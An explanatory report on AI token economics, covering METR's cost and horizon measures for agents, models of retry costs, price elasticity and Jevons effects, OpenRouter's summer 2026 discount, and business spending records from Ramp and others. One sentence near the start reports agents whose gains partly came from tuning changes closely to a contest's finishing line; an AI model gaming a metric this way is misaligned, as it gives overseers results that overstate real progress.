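The exact dollar figures mean little because METR is very unsure of the human cost. The gains are more certain, and they are small. METR's central estimate is that spending $10,000 on people would produce a gain of about 4 per cent. The contest's maintainer would have accepted only around 60 per cent of Opus 4.8's gain and half of GPT-5.5's, since some of the changes worked only because the agents had tuned them closely to the contest's finishing line.

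A firm can't get past the limit by running a cheap agent twice. METR compares the work to picking apples, where an agent that can reach only the lower branches soon clears them and leaves nothing for a second run. Cheaper tokens wouldn't have helped much either, because experiments made up 70 to 90 per cent of the cost of most runs. A tenfold cut in token prices would have lowered the total cost of those runs by only 9 to 27 per cent. METR thinks that its setup wasted computing power, but that a more efficient one probably wouldn't have raised the largest gain.

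The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that METR did not test Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5, though all three had been released by the time of the article. It also notes that most researchers use AI as a tool rather than leaving it to work alone. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people used AI this way. Participants had eight hours to speed up a training script with the help of either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight. Fable 5 therefore saved about 3.6 hours of a person's time, or about $540 at METR's wage. That could pay for many tokens, even if the agent would have had a short expenditure horizon on its own.

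### The cost of retrying long tasks

A task far beyond the horizon costs more than its length suggests, because most attempts fail. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, described the failures with one number. In his model, an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute that a person would need for the task. Its success rate then falls like the radioactivity of a decaying sample. If L is the length of the task and H is the agent's 50 per cent horizon, both in human hours:

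chance of success = (1/2)^(L ÷ H)

Doubling the length of the task squares the chance of success, so an agent with an even chance of finishing Monday's work has one chance in four of finishing Monday's and Tuesday's. Suppose that an attempt costs c dollars for each human hour of the task. Dividing by the chance of success gives the cost per success:

cost per success = c × L × 2^(L ÷ H)

A person's cost grows in proportion to the task length L, while an agent's cost is also multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with L. So however cheap tokens are, a person costs less than an agent on tasks beyond some length.

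How soon that length arrives depends on whether the failure rate is constant, and several of METR's results suggest that it isn't. If it were, the horizon for 80 per cent success would be 0.32 times as long as the horizon for 50 per cent. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. People fit the model less well. They succeeded about half the time at 1.5 hours, so they should have succeeded 6 per cent of the time at 12 hours, but they still succeeded more than 20 per cent of the time.

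In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate. An analysis by Gus Hamilton had added a second number, k, to the model:

chance of success = (1/2)^((L ÷ H)^k)

This is the old formula when k equals 1, but if k is below 1, the failure rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found a k below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and a k of 0.37 for people. Newer models had longer horizons but nearly the same k.

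The revision makes a huge difference to the cost of long tasks. The table applies both versions to an agent with a ten-hour horizon that costs 3 per cent of a $120 wage per attempt, and it assumes that this share is the same at every length:

| Length of task | Engineer | Agent, constant failure rate | Agent, falling rate (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 hours | $300 | $11 | $12 |
| 10 hours | $1,200 | $72 | $72 |
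| 20 hours | $2,400 | $288 | $206 |
| 40 hours | $4,800 | $2,304 | $708 |
| 80 hours | $9,600 | $73,728 | $3,218 |
| 160 hours | $19,200 | $38 million | $22,350 |

With a constant failure rate, the engineer becomes cheaper on tasks longer than about 51 hours. With the falling rate, the limit is about 149 hours, or nearly four working weeks. A tenfold cut in token prices raises these limits to 84 and 346 hours, while doubling the horizon raises them to 101 and 298. If the horizon doubles about every four months, it grows eightfold in a year, which would raise both limits more than a tenfold price cut would.

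The column for the falling rate may still be too optimistic, because nobody knows why the measured rate falls. Agents may make fewer mistakes as they get further into a task. But Ord pointed out in 2025 that a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same pattern even if the failure rate is constant within each task, because agents fail the hard tasks early and the remaining ones are mostly easy. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty for AI doesn't rise evenly with the time a task takes a human. Across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes but rose steadily at other lengths. A curve with a single k can't distinguish a flat stretch like that from an agent that improves as it works.

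The explanation matters because the two cases respond differently to retries. METR looked at GPT-5 on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to its horizon. The agent always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeds half the time on that last group, a second attempt at a task it has failed once has a one in six chance of success instead of one in two, so the firm would need an average of six such attempts per success instead of two.

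If checking an attempt takes a tenth of the time a person would need to do the task, the check costs $12 for every hour the person would need, more than three times as much as the tokens. The engineer is then cheaper for tasks longer than 29 hours if the failure rate is constant, or longer than 60 hours if it falls. Cutting token prices by 90% would raise these limits only to 33 and 72 hours.

Dividing the job helps much more if the firm can check each part before the next one starts. An 80-hour job split into eight ten-hour parts, with two attempts per part on average, would cost about $2,500 including the checks, compared with $9,600 for the engineer. Without the checks, all eight parts would have to succeed the first time, which happens once in 256 tries. METR chooses tasks that people can't easily divide, such as debugging a system in which each repair reveals another fault. For such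 jobs, the firm has to pay for whole attempts.

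## Predicting how spending responds to a price cut

Whether a price cut raises or lowers the total bill depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage rise in tokens bought for each one per cent fall in price. Estimates for language models range from about zero to nearly 2, largely because researchers use the term for different measurements.

### The rule for spending

If the price falls by 1 per cent and buyers buy ε per cent more tokens, spending changes by about ε − 1 per cent. Spending therefore rises if the elasticity ε is above one and falls if it is below one.

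For large price cuts, multiples work better than percentages. If the price falls f-fold and the elasticity stays the same all the way down:

tokens grow by a factor of f^ε, and spending by a factor of f^(ε − 1)

The same relation gives the elasticity from observed figures:

ε = ln(growth factor of tokens) ÷ ln(f)

A tenfold price fall then has these effects:

| Elasticity | Tokens bought | Spending |
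|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unchanged | 0.1 times |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 0.32 times |
| 1 | 10 times | Unchanged |
| 1.1 | 12.6 times | 1.3 times |
| 1.5 | 32 times | 3.2 times |

Elasticity is zero for a firm with a fixed list of jobs and a fixed way of doing them, and exactly one for a firm that always uses up a fixed budget. Uber's cap of $1,500 a month also produces an elasticity of one for any employee who reaches it.

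The elasticity may also decline as the price falls, because buyers run out of uses. *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (Hull and Sattath, 2026) studies what would happen to electricity use if cryptocurrency miners did useful computing. In one of its examples, demand is a straight-line function of price, with an elasticity of 3 at the starting price. Once the price has halved, the elasticity is 0.6 and spending is 25 per cent higher than at the start. Once the price has fallen to a tenth of its starting level, spending is 63 per cent lower than at the start. An elasticity measured on a small price cut is therefore a poor guide to the effect of a very large one.

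### When total computing rises too

The Jevons effect concerns total use of a resource, which here is computing. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, derive the condition for total computing to rise in a competitive market, where the price equals the cost of production. Buyers' total spending then equals the total cost of the computing they use. If engineers halve the computing that a token needs and sellers halve the price, total computing rises only if total spending rises, which requires an elasticity above one. An elasticity of 0.5 produces what economists call a partial rebound. A tenfold gain in efficiency then cuts total computing to 32 per cent of its old level, instead of the 10 per cent that would result if buyers used the same number of tokens as before.

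If sellers keep part of the gain, the condition is stricter. Suppose the computing per token falls g-fold but the price falls only f-fold. Total computing then rises only if:

ε > ln(g) ÷ ln(f)

For a tenfold gain in efficiency and a fivefold price cut, the elasticity has to exceed 1.43. The formula also works for a single part of the cost, such as electricity. If electricity is a fifth of the cost and engineers halve the amount used per token, the price falls by only 10 per cent. Total electricity use rises only if buyers more than double their use of tokens, which requires an elasticity above 6.6.

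When a seller funds a price cut out of its margin, each token needs as much computing as before, so any extra use raises the total amount of computing. Cheaper chips also allow computing to grow without a rise in spending. If computing gets 30 per cent cheaper in a year, the same spending buys 1.43 times as much of it.

Outsiders often can't tell whether a price cut comes from greater efficiency or a smaller profit margin. When OpenAI lowered the prices of two models in July 2026, it wrote in *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* that it was passing on efficiency gains. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) notes that cheaper Chinese models had put the company under pressure, so part of the cut may have come out of its margin.

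### Why growth in tokens is not enough

Many people infer a Jevons effect from charts that show prices falling while token use rises. In a16z's *Jevons or Bust*, the price of a million tokens on OpenRouter falls to about a third over most of 2025, while use grows fivefold. If the lower price caused all of that growth, the elasticity is 1.5. But if use would have tripled anyway, because models improved and new customers arrived, the lower price explains only the remaining 1.7-fold growth, and the elasticity is below 0.5. *Jevons or Bust* acknowledges that looking at a chart does not establish a correlation.

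The same calculation can give absurd results. *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls* (Vercel, 2026) reports that the average price on Vercel's gateway fell 13.6 per cent in one month while spending grew 37 per cent, which would mean an elasticity above 3. Part of such a price fall may also come from agents' cheap cached tokens making up a larger share of use. He et al. call falling prices and growing use "consistent with a Jevons-like rebound", but the same figures are also consistent with an elasticity well below one.

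Comparing different models on the same date tends to produce the opposite error, understating how much use responds to price. Aubakirova and colleagues found that across the models on OpenRouter, a 10 per cent lower price was associated with only 0.5 to 0.7 per cent more use, an elasticity of about 0.06. They did not try to establish cause and effect. Better models usually cost more, but their quality still attracts buyers. In their data, Claude Sonnet 4 cost 37 times as much per token as Qwen 2 7B, a small open model, yet had thousands of times the use.

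### More jobs, bigger jobs and new suppliers

A seller's volume is the product of three numbers:

tokens sold = jobs in the whole market × tokens per job × the seller's share of all tokens

All three can respond to a price cut, and the seller's elasticity is the sum of their responses. If every seller cuts prices equally, each seller's share stays roughly the same, so only the first two responses matter.

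Suppose token prices halve for the firm that runs 400 agent jobs a month at $2.01 each. The firm finds another 150 jobs worth running at the new price. It also gives 100 of its 550 jobs to a team of agents that uses 3.75 times as many tokens.

| | Tokens, measured in single-agent jobs | Monthly bill | Elasticity so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | 400 | $804 | – |
| With 150 more jobs | 550 | $553 | 0.46 |
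| With a team for 100 of the jobs | 825 | $829 | 1.04 |

If the firm had only added the extra jobs, its bill would have fallen by almost a third. Because it also changed the design, the bill ends up slightly higher than before.

Suppose that one seller with a tenth of the market halves its price while its rivals keep theirs unchanged. Its sales rise from 100 units to 250. Of the extra 150 units, 120 come from rivals' customers and 30 are new demand. The seller's elasticity is 1.3, and its revenue rises by 25 per cent. But total sales across the market grow by only 3 per cent, from 1,000 units to 1,030, and total spending falls by nearly 10 per cent. Applying this seller's elasticity to the whole market would wrongly predict a rise in total spending.

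Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, model the first two responses. In their model, a firm's token use equals its output times the tokens per unit of output, and the second number depends on how complex an agent the firm builds. With all the responses written as positive numbers:

elasticity = scale response + (response of complexity to price × response of tokens to complexity)

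The scale response is the rise in output for each 1 per cent fall in price. They call the product in brackets the architectural intensity effect. They assume that token use rises linearly with complexity, and that each increase in complexity improves the result by less than the one before. Firms then choose the most profitable level of complexity.

Zhang and Zhang choose parameters so that an advanced agent uses ten times as many tokens as a simple prompt. For such an agent, a 1 per cent increase in complexity raises token use by 0.9 per cent. If the scale response is 0.5, firms must increase complexity by at least 0.56 per cent for each 1 per cent price cut to bring the elasticity up to one.

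Zhang and Zhang got an elasticity of 1.42 when they halved the price in a simulation. The figure comes from their own equations and chosen parameters, with no data on how buyers reacted to a price, although they describe it as empirical verification. It also depends heavily on the assumption that extra complexity never stops helping. For very complex agents, their equations imply that a firm does best by spending a nearly fixed share of the output's value on tokens, so tokens per job almost double when the price halves. This intensity effect alone gives an elasticity close to one, so even a small rise in output takes the total above one.

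In real work, using more tokens often stops improving the results after some point. In Tran and Kiela's tests, raising the reasoning limit beyond 1,000 tokens barely improved a single agent's accuracy. A firm whose work follows this pattern has little reason to use more tokens per job, however cheap they become.

Real designs also change in steps, so the measured elasticity depends on which step a price cut reaches. Suppose a firm would use the team for a job if it cost less than $4. At today's price the team costs $7.54, so the firm uses one agent. When the price halves, the team costs $3.77 and the firm switches to it. Its tokens per job rise 3.75-fold, which is an elasticity of 1.9. If the price then falls another fivefold and the firm keeps the same team, its elasticity over the full tenfold fall is 0.57.

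### Comparing hosts of the same model

To separate price from quality, Demirer and colleagues compared companies that host the same open model at different prices. Their study also uses data from Microsoft's Azure cloud service, but the elasticities come only from open models on OpenRouter, whose daily prices and token counts they collected from its website. They fitted this equation:

log(tokens) = −ε × log(price) + speed, delay and context length + effect of the model on that day + usual effect of the host for that model + error

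The model-day effect absorbs anything that changes demand for a model at every host that day, such as good publicity. The host effect absorbs lasting differences between hosts, such as reputation. The elasticity measures how much a host's share of a model's tokens grows when its price falls relative to other hosts' prices.

Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, later repeated the regressions with OpenRouter's internal records:

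| What the comparison holds constant | Demirer and colleagues | Borri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The day | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| The day and the model | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| The model on that day, and the host's usual sales of it | 1.11 | −0.28 |

Demirer and colleagues prefer the estimate of 1.11 and conclude that a Jevons effect is unlikely in the short run. Customers who switch hosts add to the cheaper host's elasticity but not to the market's, so the market's elasticity should be much smaller than 1.11 and is probably below one. OpenRouter's software also chooses the host for many requests, partly by price, so some of the measured response doesn't reflect buyers' decisions.

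That conclusion is reasonable, but the estimate behind it is weak. Its standard error of 0.22 gives a 95 per cent interval from about 0.7 to 1.5. In the strictest regression by Borri and colleagues, the elasticity is slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero. A true elasticity of zero between hosts of the same model would be odd, since buyers can get the same model for less. Daily price differences between hosts are probably a poor way to detect how buyers respond. Borri and colleagues also found that the average price customers paid fell by about 30 per cent during the 2025 period that Demirer and colleagues studied, while the average posted price stayed roughly constant.

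The method can't detect whether firms redesign their products either. It controls for each model on each day, which removes all growth in a model's total use, including any growth that lower prices caused. Few firms would also rebuild a product around a discount that one host might withdraw the following week. Demirer and colleagues accept that firms need time to decide how far to use language models, and that price falls over several years could have a much larger effect than daily changes.

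Their case studies of new models give some evidence on this slower response. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet appeared in February 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost nearly as many tokens as the new model gained. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast and cheap model released the same month, took little usage from its competitors, and total usage on OpenRouter grew along with its own. Gemini 2.5 Flash followed a similar pattern. Cheap models may therefore attract new work, although these comparisons have no control group and total usage was already growing.

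### OpenRouter's summer discount

A much larger price change came in the summer of 2026. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* describes a promotion from 27 July to 14 August that halved the price of two OpenAI models, Luna (the cheapest GPT-5.6 model) and Terra (the mid-range one). On 30 July, OpenAI also cut its list prices, by 80 per cent for Luna and 20 per cent for Terra. The price per million input tokens therefore changed three times:

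| | Before 27 July | 27–29 July | 30 July to 14 August | From 15 August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | $1.00 | $0.50 | $0.10 | $0.20 |
| Terra | $2.50 | $1.25 | $1.00 | $2.00 |

Sol, the flagship of the same family, stayed at full price until 17 August. OpenRouter compared average daily use during the promotion with the period from 8 to 26 July. The spending and elasticity below assume that the deeper discount applied throughout, which makes both slightly too low:

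| | Price cut | Tokens | Spending | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | 90% | 13.8 times | 1.4 times | 1.1 |
| Terra | 60% | 5.6 times | 2.2 times | 1.9 |
| Sol | None | 1.1 times | 1.1 times | – |

The discounts clearly raised use. The increase began immediately, use of the full-price model hardly changed, and use of Sol itself jumped when OpenRouter halved its price on 17 August. It is much less clear whether either elasticity is above one.

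OpenAI had launched all three models on 9 July, so the baseline consists almost entirely of their first weeks on sale, when customers were still trying them out. Luna's elasticity is one if its use would have grown by 38 per cent without the discount, and below one if its use would have grown by more. For Terra, the threshold is 124 per cent. Use of Sol, which was not discounted, grew by 11 per cent, which suggests that underlying growth was below both thresholds, but Sol may have lost customers to the other two models.

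Use after the promotion casts doubt on the figures. The prices of Luna and Terra doubled on 15 August, yet over the next six days their combined daily use was 1.38 times the average during the discount. Price alone can't explain that rise. In a thread about the results, OpenRouter attributed it mostly to "a few whales", or very large customers. Only 32 per cent of the promotion's more than 100,000 users had used either model again by then. If a few accounts could raise the total that much afterwards, a few may also have produced much of the increase during the discount.

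Even a precise elasticity for Luna or Terra would mostly measure switching from other models. The two models together had 0.7 per cent of OpenRouter's tokens before the promotion, so they could grow many times over by attracting a small part of other models' use. Their share rose to 7.8 per cent, and OpenRouter reports that about three quarters of the gain came from rival labs and the rest from other OpenAI models.

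Those shares don't show how many tokens moved between models. Rivals' total use rose gently during the promotion, and any growth in Luna and Terra lowers everyone else's share, even if all of that growth is new work. Rivals also started with a much larger share. They lost about 6 per cent of it, while OpenAI's other models lost about 30 per cent of theirs, so the discount had a much larger proportional effect on OpenAI's own models.

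OpenAI's token volume on OpenRouter about doubled while its share of traffic rose from 7.1 to 12.4 per cent. If its volume exactly doubled, OpenRouter's total traffic grew by about 15 per cent, and some of that growth would have come without a discount.

Even traffic that was new to OpenRouter may not have added to total use. The extra 50 per cent discount applied to purchases through OpenRouter, so a firm that normally bought directly from OpenAI could halve its price by sending its requests through OpenRouter instead. Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026) reports that rising bills were leading companies to seek cheaper models in those weeks.

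OpenRouter has a commercial interest in the result. It charges a 5.5 per cent fee when customers buy credit, according to Demirer and colleagues, and evidence that discounts attract customers may persuade other labs to offer them. Prominent placement could also have helped. OpenRouter's *Discounted AI Model Prices* page lists OpenAI's models first and the others by size of discount, though it may have looked different in July.

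The promotion also shows why computing and spending can change by different amounts. Suppose that OpenAI's 80 per cent list-price cut for Luna reflected a fivefold gain in efficiency, and that the extra discount was purely promotional. The computing used to produce Luna's tokens would then have risen about 2.8-fold, twice as much as customers' spending on them.

### Choosing an elasticity for a forecast

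None of these studies measures how the whole market responds to a price fall that lasts for years. The closest comparison may be rented cloud computers, for which Hull and Sattath collected three sets of estimates. A study of Amazon's early cloud service in 2013 found an elasticity of 1.2. Two more recent studies found averages between 0.63 and 0.94 for different groups of machines, and about 0.5 where customers could choose between spare capacity and guaranteed machines. Demand may have become less responsive as the market matured, but the studies also used different methods. Demand for tokens might be more elastic, because a firm can redesign its system to replace one model call with a team of agents much more easily than it can find a use for fifteen times as many servers.

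A market forecast should therefore cover elasticities above and below one. If prices fall tenfold, spending would fall by two thirds at an elasticity of 0.5 but grow 2.5-fold at 1.4. If the true elasticity is close to one, spending hardly depends on how fast prices fall. At 1.1, for example, spending grows by 17 per cent after a fivefold price fall and by 29 per cent after a thirteenfold one. Token use is far more sensitive, growing 6-fold in the first case and 17-fold in the second.

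A single firm can estimate its own response more directly. Its managers can list the jobs they would add, and the jobs they would switch to a team of agents, if tokens cost half as much and then a tenth as much. They can then calculate the firm's bill at each price, as in the example of the 400 jobs. The elasticities of Luna and Terra are of little use here because they mostly measure how many customers will change models for a discount.

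## Reading the spending record of 2025 and 2026

Businesses spent many times more on tokens in early 2026 than a year earlier. In late summer their spending levelled off because the average price fell about as fast as token use grew. Most of the published figures come from companies that each see only part of the market, and journalists and analysts have more than once mistaken one quantity for another. Readers can catch many of these errors with the spend identity, because the growth factor of spending must equal the growth factor of tokens multiplied by that of the average price.

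### The surge

Ramp, the business-payments company, sees what its customers pay AI providers. Its *Spring 2026 Business Spending Report* (2026) puts average monthly spending on tokens at 13 times the January 2025 level, faster growth than in any other category the company tracks. Ramp's *The tokenmaxxing comedown* gives January 2026 as the end of that period, so spending grew by an average of about 24 per cent a month. The spring report lists as a failed prediction that token prices would approach zero and spending would level off, but spending did level off within six months.

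A different Ramp series stalled during the surge. Ramp's *Business AI adoption flatlines* (2025) reports that 45 per cent of businesses paid for AI in November 2025, no more than in the month before. Adoption counts a firm once, whether it pays $20 or $2 million, so the figure stayed flat while spending kept rising because existing customers were buying far more.

Uber used up its annual budget for two programming agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, in four months, according to *TokenBudgeting*, a report by the research firm SemiAnalysis (Huang, Brookhart and Patel, 2026). It was therefore spending on these tools at three times the planned rate, which is less alarming than if it had overspent that much on all its AI. Uber's president, Andrew Macdonald, said it was hard to link the rising Claude bill to more useful features for customers.

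Ramp also mentions reports that the software company ServiceNow had used up its annual budget, and a consultant's story of a client that spent half a billion dollars in one month because nobody had set usage limits. The second story is anonymous and extreme. Among Ramp's biggest spenders, AI costs jump by 50 per cent or more in about one month out of four, which is a more useful figure for planning a budget. Such a firm can overrun a monthly limit even if its forecast for the year is right.

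### Tokenmaxxing and the caps that followed

Some of the surge came from "tokenmaxxing", the practice of using as many tokens as possible, usually because an employer treats heavy use as a sign of productivity. At Meta, an employee built a dashboard that ranked the company's 250 heaviest users. Huang and colleagues report that it showed more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, including about 280 billion used by one person. They also report that employees competed for titles such as "Token Legend" by leaving agents to do research for hours. At $1 per million tokens, the leading user's month would have cost $280,000. These tokens count as growth in use, but they are weak evidence of how much useful work buyers want done at a given price.

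Meta and Amazon closed their leaderboards in the spring. Axios' *Revenge of the AI bubble* describes how Amazon's employees had climbed the rankings with throwaway tasks, and how GitHub shocked heavy users of its Copilot assistant by switching to usage-based billing. Microsoft began cancelling direct licences for Claude Code. The consultancy Bain surveyed 951 large companies and found that AI had saved them much less than they had projected, yet most still planned to spend more.

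Huang and colleagues thought the press had exaggerated the retreat. After talking to more than 50 customers, they blamed the overruns at Meta and Uber on poor incentives and lax oversight, which they did not find elsewhere. Most of the companies did set limits, but the limits varied widely:

| Employer | Limit per employee per month |
|---|---|
| Large US aerospace and defence manufacturer | $250 |
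| Large pharmaceutical company | $500 |
| Cybersecurity company | $800 for juniors, $1,600 to $4,000 for senior staff |
| Uber | $1,500, with exceptions on request |
| Workday and Stripe | About $2,000 |

At many of these organisations, most employees stayed far below the limit, so a cap mainly affected a few heavy users. At the aerospace manufacturer, some of those users spent their first month's $250 in four days. Other controls lowered the price per token. A travel-technology company with 1,500 employees, which spent just under $10 million a year on AI, replaced Opus with the cheaper Claude Sonnet as its default model. One airline set each project's token budget as a share of the revenue it expected from the project. Of these controls, the airline's best fits the view that spending depends on what the work is worth.

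Some employees also drafted their ideas in Microsoft's Copilot chatbot, which their company's subscription covered, and saved their metered tokens for Claude or Codex. Counts of paid tokens therefore exclude that drafting.

On 30 June, Huang and colleagues predicted that the programming interfaces of OpenAI and Anthropic would keep growing at the same monthly rate for the foreseeable future. Ramp's customers stopped increasing their token spending in August, so the forecast failed for that group within weeks. The interviews could still be accurate about the companies they covered. But the team met some of its contacts at an AI and data conference, where enthusiastic buyers are easy to find, and SemiAnalysis sells investors a financial model of the token market.

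### A price index mistaken for spending

In June 2026 Rogelberg reported that spending on language models had doubled since late 2025, citing Silicon Data's Token Expenditure Index. Despite its name, the index tracks a price. Salas describes it as a daily weighted average of the market price paid per million tokens across more than 400 models, in *LLM Token Expenditure Index*, a post on the forum of the investment professionals' body CFA UK.

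An average price can double while spending falls. Suppose a firm buys 100 million tokens at $1 per million and pays $100. It then cuts its total use to 40 million tokens and moves half of that to a model that costs $3 per million. The index for this firm doubles to $2 per million, but its bill falls to $80.

Read correctly, the doubling means that the average token became more expensive between late 2025 and May 2026, because buyers chose costlier models or used more of the costlier kinds of token. This almost reverses the article's account, in which tokens were getting cheaper and companies were spending more as a result. Total spending rose a great deal in that period, as the economist Torsten Slok argued, but part of the rise came from the higher average price, so it can't simply be a response to cheaper tokens. The price of a fixed capability may have been falling throughout.

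Descriptions of the index also differ on the weights. Salas describes an average weighted by expenditure, while Phillips (2026), in *The AI boom has a new complication*, describes one weighted by volume. If buyers use 90 million tokens at $1 per million and 10 million at $10, the volume-weighted average is $1.90, which is total spending divided by total tokens. The expenditure-weighted average is $5.74, because the expensive tokens account for more than half of the spending. Only the volume-weighted average can be used as the price in the spend identity.

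### Prices halve and spending goes flat

By October 2026, both of the indexes that Phillips follows had fallen by about half:

| Index | Coverage | Peak | October 2026 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon Data | Over 400 models from many providers | $2.07 in late May | Under $1 | 54% |
| Ramp | Businesses' purchases from OpenAI and Anthropic | $1.22 in late February | About $0.63 | 48% |

The two indexes moved in the same direction, but they peaked three months apart and at very different prices. Silicon Data's average is higher, which is odd because it includes many cheap models that Ramp's leaves out. Weighting by spending would explain this, as would a different treatment of cached tokens.

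Ramp's own figures for the spring don't quite agree either. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*, from September, puts the year's peak at $1.15, in March. An article on the site of the Ohio broadcaster WHIO gives Ramp's average for April as 72 cents. The April figure probably comes from a different sample or calculation, since otherwise most of the fall would have happened in a few weeks of spring. Anyone quoting a fall in prices should take the start and end figures from the same series.

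The WHIO article also reports Ramp's figure that $1,000 bought 704 million GPT-5.5 tokens, or $1.42 per million. That is far below the list price even for uncached input, so most of those tokens must have come from the cache.

Phillips's sources give several reasons for the fall in the average price: OpenAI and Anthropic cut prices, customers moved to cheaper models, and agents used more cached tokens. Ramp's data allow a rough estimate of how much the move from frontier to other models contributed. Roytburg (2026), in *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, reports that frontier models' share of tokens fell from about 53 per cent in early August to 45 per cent by September. In September they accounted for 67.7 per cent of spending, so a frontier token cost, on average, about 2.6 times as much as a non-frontier one. The change in share would have lowered the average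 price by only about 7 per cent. Over roughly the same weeks, the effective price fell 22 per cent at Anthropic and 38 per cent at OpenAI. Most of that must have come from price cuts, more caching, or shifts between models within the frontier and non-frontier groups.

The release of Claude Fable 5, the best model on the market, did not reverse the trend. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* reports that in the month after its release, the model made up only 6 per cent of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4 per cent of the money they spent on them. Ramp concluded that buyers had reached a limit on what they would pay for better performance. One month of data may be too little to support that conclusion, since companies need time to test a new model before they move their work to it.

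In August and September, Ramp's customers used more tokens but spent no more on them. Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, told Phillips that he had never seen this before. Among the top 1 per cent of firms by spending per employee, the median firm appeared to cut back by 9.7 per cent in August.

Much of that cut could come from the way Ramp compiles the figures. It first published $7,400 per employee for July, then raised this to $7,976 as late transactions arrived. Ramp compared its first estimate for August, $7,205, with the revised July figure. Compared with the first estimate for July, the fall is only 2.6 per cent. Ramp warned that the August figure could change and that many engineers take holidays then.

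Kharazian (2026) reports in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* that AI spending rose 1.65 per cent in October, to a new peak, while the average price per million tokens fell 21 per cent over the latest month. If both figures cover the same weeks and purchases, token use grew about 29 per cent. Token spending grew 2.1 per cent at OpenAI and 0.5 per cent at Anthropic. If later transactions raise the October total as much as they raised the July figure for the top firms, spending growth was closer to 10 per cent. The first estimates show that the very fast growth had ended, but they are too rough to distinguish flat spending from modest growth.

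While total spending stayed flat, its split among departments changed. Customer service and support teams made up 13.3 per cent of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department in October, up from 0.8 per cent in June. If total spending had been the same in both months, all other departments together would have cut theirs by about an eighth. Engineering still accounted for 72 per cent, but its spending was below the summer's peak. Kharazian expects customer-service work to go mostly to cheap, fast models, which would increase token use much more than spending.

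The Paypers' *Ramp launches AI Token Spend Management platform* reports that Ramp sells software that helps finance teams control their AI bills. Alarming stories about those bills help to sell the software, so Ramp's commentary calls for some caution, but this commercial interest could hardly explain both a 13-fold surge and a flat autumn. The product's effect on Ramp's sample may matter more. Ramp's detailed data on tokens and models come from the product's users, who are more often technology firms than the companies in its other data. Firms that buy a tool for cutting costs also probably move to cheaper models sooner than others do.

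### Why other counts for the autumn disagree

EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026) uses OpenRouter's own figures to compare paid use in the weeks of 5 January and 16 November. Tokens grew 44-fold and spending 7.6-fold, so the average price per token fell by 83 per cent. In the most recent four weeks, tokens grew 39 per cent and spending hardly changed. The figures exclude free models, resellers, and customers who use their own accounts with a provider.

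A third set of figures looks more encouraging. EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) reports that spending rose 8 per cent in November, after rising 40 per cent in October.

| Count | Period | Tokens | Average price | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp | October, against September | About +29%, by calculation | −21% | +1.65% |
| OpenRouter | Four weeks to mid-November, against the previous four | +39% | −28%, by calculation | About 0% |
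| Third count | November, against October | +79% | −39% | +8% |
| Third count | October, against September | – | – | +40% |

The third count is arithmetically consistent, since 1.79 × 0.61 is about 1.09. But EconoTimes doesn't name its source, and it published the November figures on the 26th, before the month ended. The data probably come from OpenRouter or a similar platform. The article names two models whose use rose, Tencent's Hy4 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017. According to *周Token消耗榜*, a weekly ranking on the Chinese technology site DoNews, the DeepSeek model alone accounted for 28 per cent of OpenRouter's tokens in the week to 15 November. EconoTimes also describes its later article on OpenRouter as an extension of this one.

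If the source is OpenRouter, the 79 per cent rise still needs explaining. OpenRouter's total traffic, including free models, grew by 8.25 per cent in one week of early November and by 0.48 per cent in the next. Steady growth of about 14 per cent a week would be needed to reach 79 per cent in a month. Very fast growth in late October could explain the difference, as could free models becoming paid. When a model's free trial ends, its remaining users start to count as paid use even if their usage stays the same. MiniMax M3.1 Flash had recently become paid in this way, although its traffic then fell.

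The largest disagreement with Ramp is over October, when one count shows spending up 40 per cent and the other shows it up 1.65 per cent. The two counts probably cover very different purchases. In mid-November, Chinese models accounted for 79 per cent of the tokens among OpenRouter's top 20 models, and the four most used were all Chinese. Ramp's price index tracks purchases from OpenAI and Anthropic, and in September Ramp found that only 3.6 per cent of businesses on its platform paid for services that host open models. A rush to a cheap new DeepSeek model could therefore greatly change the traffic on a platform like OpenRouter and barely change Ramp's figures. If a firm moves a job from Claude to DeepSeek through such a platform, its spending falls in one count and rises in the other, even if the overall market has not grown.

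Even reports on the same platform can conflict. DoNews puts OpenRouter's traffic at 211 trillion tokens in the week to 15 November. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) puts it at 210 trillion the following week and calls that a rise of 8.2 per cent. Either OpenRouter revised its figures or the two outlets counted different things.

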